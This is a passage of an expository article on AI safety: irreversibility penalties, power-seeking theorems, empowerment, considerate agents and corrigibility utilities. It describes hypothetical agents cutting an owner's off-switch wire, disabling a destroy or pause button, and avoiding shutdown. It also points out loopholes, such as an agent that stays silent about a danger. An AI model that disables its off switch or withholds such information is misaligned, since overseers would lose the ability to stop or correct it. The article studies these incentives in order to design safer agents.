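| As in the first row, with every amount ten times larger | wait for it | never build | build now | 60: wait for it |

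The fixed penalty works in the first row only because it equals the quasi-option value there. With no report to wait for, it stops a worthwhile project. When the stakes are ten times larger, it is too low, and the agent builds at once because 40 − 6 = 34 is more than the 30 for waiting. Fixed-weight penalties for losing reachability have the same problem.

Legal scholars have defended something close to a derived price for keeping options open. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm as paying a premium to stay flexible "while new information is acquired". He finds that American environmental law implicitly recognizes option value.

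A derived price needs the most knowledge, and it is least reliable when the agent is overconfident. If the agent believes the project will succeed with probability p, and building still looks worthwhile on average, the derived price is 12(1 − p). At p = 0.95 this is only 0.6, less than the cost of waiting, so the agent builds at once. If the true probability is 0.5, it gets 4 on average, when waiting would have given it 9. A prohibition would have been worse, because an agent that never builds gets nothing.

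The ranking changes when the possible loss is much larger. Suppose the bad result is −100 and the agent is 99.5% sure of the good one. The derived price is then 0.5, so the agent builds at once, and its true average result is −40. A prohibition limits the loss from overconfidence to the 9 the agent could have earned by waiting for the report.

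## Keeping people's options open, including the option to stop a system

An agent that must keep its own home reachable has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because an agent that is off can't return anywhere.

Suppose the agent in world 2, where the pit has a ladder, has an owner with a remote control. At each step, she has a 1% chance of pressing its button, which sends the agent to a fourth state, off, forever. At home, the agent can spend a step cutting a wire, which disables the button before she can react. The table gives the value, from home, of going to the pit and staying there.

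| Reward | Leave the wire alone | Cut the wire first |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step in the pit | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| The same, minus 10 for each step in a state with no way home | −0.97 | 7.29 |

With the ordinary reward, cutting the wire gains the agent less than 0.01, because it delays the pit by a step. The penalty for having no way home raises this gain to more than 8. A strict prohibition also drives the agent to cut the wire. While the button works, every other action could lead to the off state, so the algorithm that removes risky actions leaves cutting the wire as the agent's only choice at home.

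The designer could count being switched off as being home, but the agent could then jump into the pit in world 1 and still meet the requirement, because its owner could switch it off there. Requiring a way home only while the agent is running is better, but an agent stuck in a pit with no ladder could still escape its penalty by getting its owner to switch it off.

### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

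An agent may avoid shutdown even if nobody has told it to keep anything reachable. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies where optimal policies lead under most reward functions. Suppose the agent in the example can switch itself off at home and maximizes its average reward per step in the long run. If home, field, pit and off have four different rewards, it will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states. In the other 18, the optimal agent never switches itself off.

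Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting all the versions of a reward function that result from redistributing its values among the states. They prove that ending up in one particular state forever is optimal for no more of these versions than ending up elsewhere, provided that the agent could also settle in some other state. The off state has no exit, so an agent that ends up elsewhere has never entered it.

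They also define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions R, and V\*(s) is the highest value the agent can attain for R. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, the agent's power at home is about 0.8, the expected maximum of four such numbers. In off it is 0.5, because the agent has to accept whatever reward off happens to have. An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal more often, however. In one counterexample, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for a third of reward functions, while one that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest.

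The result about shutdown assumes a finite, fully observed environment and an agent that is optimal for long-run average reward. For agents that discount the future, the proof requires the futures open after one of two actions to include a relabeled copy of those open after the other, a symmetry that few environments have. Turner and colleagues also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards, not arbitrary ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize, and cites an extension of the theory to goals that agents learn in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the further step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, which Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture without an extended argument.

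Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. The theory suggests that optimal agents tend not to break a vase right away, because an intact vase leaves them more options. But they protect only their own options, which may conflict with people's.

### Putting other people in the formula

To protect people, the designer has to evaluate their abilities instead of the agent's. As with the owner's recall button, she can fix the robot's policy and require one or both of the following at every state the robot may enter:

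- ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F goal: the person can reach her goal, whatever others do.
- ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off: the person can switch the robot off.

Cutting the wire violates the second requirement, although the robot can still get home. A real off switch also needs a deadline, because F off ("eventually off") allows a shutdown that takes a year.

A graph of the agent's own moves was enough when only its options mattered, but the designer now also needs a model of the person. That model must cover what she can do, since a robot may reach a shelf that she can't, and what she knows, such as the current password to her account. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend a method for avoiding physical side effects to some changes in what others know or believe in *Epistemic Side Effects*, but consider the general problem an open challenge. The model must also cover what she will notice, because she won't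 press a stop button if she has no idea that anything is wrong.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define harmful side effects by how a plan affects other agents' ability to act, then compute plans that minimize them. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. In their model, one agent learns a task and finishes it, and others then use the same space. When the learning agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

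γα Σ P(V) V(s′),

where each V is a possible value function of a later agent, P(V) is its probability, and α is a weight. The future-task method, by contrast, counts only what the learning agent itself could do later.

The two methods were compared in a simulated kitchen. In Salad, leaving the fridge open spoils the next cook's food. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy, so the agent has to disinfect the kitchen (two steps) instead of just cleaning it (one step). In Salt, the next cook is shorter than the agent. In Cookies, the next cook needs a hot oven. Each table cell gives the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

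| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Based on the agent's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Based on the next cook's tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The agent that considered only its own abilities cleaned the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, and put the salt on a high shelf.

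Another version of the reward is closer to a modal objective because it counts only whether later agents can start their tasks. In one test, an agent could leave the key to a mail room in any of three places. With α = 1, it chose the nearest place, which 40% of the other agents could reach. With α = 5, it walked farther, to a place 80% of them could reach, and with α = 25, it walked to a place all of them could reach.

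In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) let two agents work at the same time with a single key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key if α is above 1/90. If α is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, so the first loses 8 points and the second gains 8.

In most of the 2022 experiments, the agent knew exactly what later agents would want. An agent with a wrong model of other people could harm them while trying to help. The extra reward may also discourage the agent from finishing, because it is penalized for its effects on others only when it finishes.

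### Empowerment

Another approach does without a list of what people want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an actor can influence the future. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe it as the capacity of a channel from the actor's actions to later states:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; s′),

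where p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, and I(a; s′) is the number of bits that the later state s′ reveals about the action a. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the actor can reach in the chosen number of steps.

In the original three-state example, an agent in the field can be in any of three states after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the pit, its empowerment is 1 bit with a ladder and 0 without one. With a slippery ladder that the agent climbs successfully one time in ten, empowerment is about 0.05 bits. EF home is true in the pit with either ladder, so empowerment reflects a difference in reliability that the formula does not.

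But like relative reachability, empowerment gives home no more weight than any other state. Someone who can reach 1,000 states loses only about 0.0014 bits of empowerment if she can no longer reach the one where a dangerous machine is off. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends on how many steps one counts. In one of their examples, it keeps alternating between one value for even numbers of steps and another for odd numbers.

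An agent that maximizes its own empowerment avoids being switched off, because its empowerment would then be 0 bits. To help people, an agent should maximize their empowerment instead. In *AvE* (2020), a robot might open doors so that a person can go to more places, without guessing where she wants to go. Computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method uses a proxy that, according to Heitzig and Potham, measures how widely the final states vary under random actions. The paper reports that the method helped real users control a simulated system. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that learns representations of states and actions from experience. The assistant is rewarded according to how much knowing the person's action improves the prediction of a future state.

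Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that maximizing a person's empowerment sometimes worked better than inferring her goal, but object that empowerment may count control over features nobody wants to control. For example, being able to set ten lamp switches gives her 10 bits of empowerment, while being able to choose whether a machine runs or stops gives her 1.

Heitzig and Potham use a measure based on possible goals and on how well people can actually pursue them. A person's power in state s is

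W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum is over her possible goals g, and V(s, g) is the probability that she would achieve g, considering her beliefs, habits and mistakes. The exponent ζ is above 1, which favors reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits.

A robot built to increase this measure would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because people make mistakes and waiting keeps the choice open. In one simple model where people make errors 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying. In a small grid world, a robot whose only objective was to increase a person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the person's way in all five training runs. The tests involved no real people, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent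 attempts to make the method fail.

Even this robot might not keep its stop switch working. If it can disable either a pause button or a destroy button, it will usually disable only the destroy button, because it can't help anyone once it is destroyed. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too.

### Keeping the switch usable

An agent may have its own reason to leave the switch alone if it knows, as in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), that its estimate of its utility may be wrong. A person who knows how an action will turn out is then as useful to the agent as the report was to the planner with the irreversible project. With the same payoffs of 20 or −12 and no penalty for waiting, letting the person decide is worth 10 on average, compared with 4 for acting at once. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2. An agent that is certain of getting 20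 gains nothing from the switch.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a working off switch part of the agent's utility. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi adopts five conditions from Soares and colleagues: the agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the switch, must not try to get it pressed, must build only helpers that also respect shutdown, and must otherwise pursue its task.

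In the one-round version, the agent can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for the person's answer, or switch itself off. Let u be 1 in states where waiting and then receiving the answer "off" would shut the agent down, and 0 in other states. The agent may not know the true state, so it receives a penalty of

|E_b[u] − E_b′[u]|,

where b is its belief before the round and b′ its belief afterward. This is the change in its estimate of the probability that the switch works. Like a modal reward, it depends on what would happen if the person said "off", even if she never does. Because the penalty covers changes in both directions, it would also discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch.

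The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: minus the penalty above.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: minus a version of the attainable utility penalty, based on the agent's beliefs.
5. The task: a utility between −B and B.

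For deference to come first, the weights must satisfy

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

The left side is what the agent gains in deference by waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain in truthfulness, low impact and the task by not waiting. Switch access doesn't appear because waiting leaves the switch as it was. With two similar conditions on the weights, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in one round waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It then does the task as well as these requirements allow. The limit B is needed because an unlimited task reward could outweigh deference, as it can outweigh a fixed penalty.

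An agent that meets these conditions can still do more harm than good, and a beneficial agent can violate them. Nayebi needs two more assumptions to guarantee that the agent's average effect isn't negative. "Vigilance" means that the person always says "off" when stopping has a higher expected utility than acting, given what she knows. "Caution" means that stopping isn't harmful on average.

Nayebi extends the result to several rounds, with imperfectly learned utilities and helpers that inherit those utilities, but the conditions are so strict that it applies to very few agents. Three safety margins must each be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these margins is always less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄. The discount factor must therefore be below 1/9, so the agent gives little weight even to its next step. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of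 failure over ten rounds includes a factor of more than a billion, so it guarantees nothing unless the errors are extremely small. The one-round theorem doesn't have this problem.

Checking an agent that someone has tampered with is even harder. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. A randomized algorithm can check a limited number of steps in polynomial time.

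### Conflicting, unwanted and unused options

Protecting one person's options can take away another's. In an example from *Be Considerate*, an agent that gives enough weight to a neighbor's garden builds a fence around it, so a third person has to take a longer route. Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's power limits such trades. It doesn't allow taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice for the sake of any gain to a person who already has at least that much choice. This limit doesn't settle who should control a stop switch. If every visitor to a hospital could stop a machine, patients could no longer rely on it. A requirement that a machine stay stoppable therefore has to specify who must be able to stop it.

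People can also have too many options. In Heitzig and Potham's model, if each option serves a different goal, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably a person chooses the option she wants. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. She then picks the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 28% if there are 20. More options can also be dangerous if one of them is a way for her to hurt herself. The robot would provide that option only if it expected her almost certainly not to use it that way.

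A person who can stop a robot may not know when she should. ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off can be true throughout a disaster, because it requires only that she could stop the robot. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit assumes that she presses the switch whenever the information she has favors stopping, but it doesn't ensure that she has the information she needs. The truthfulness utility doesn't ensure this either, because it penalizes only false messages. An agent that sends no messages gets the full score, even if it knows about a danger that she can't see.
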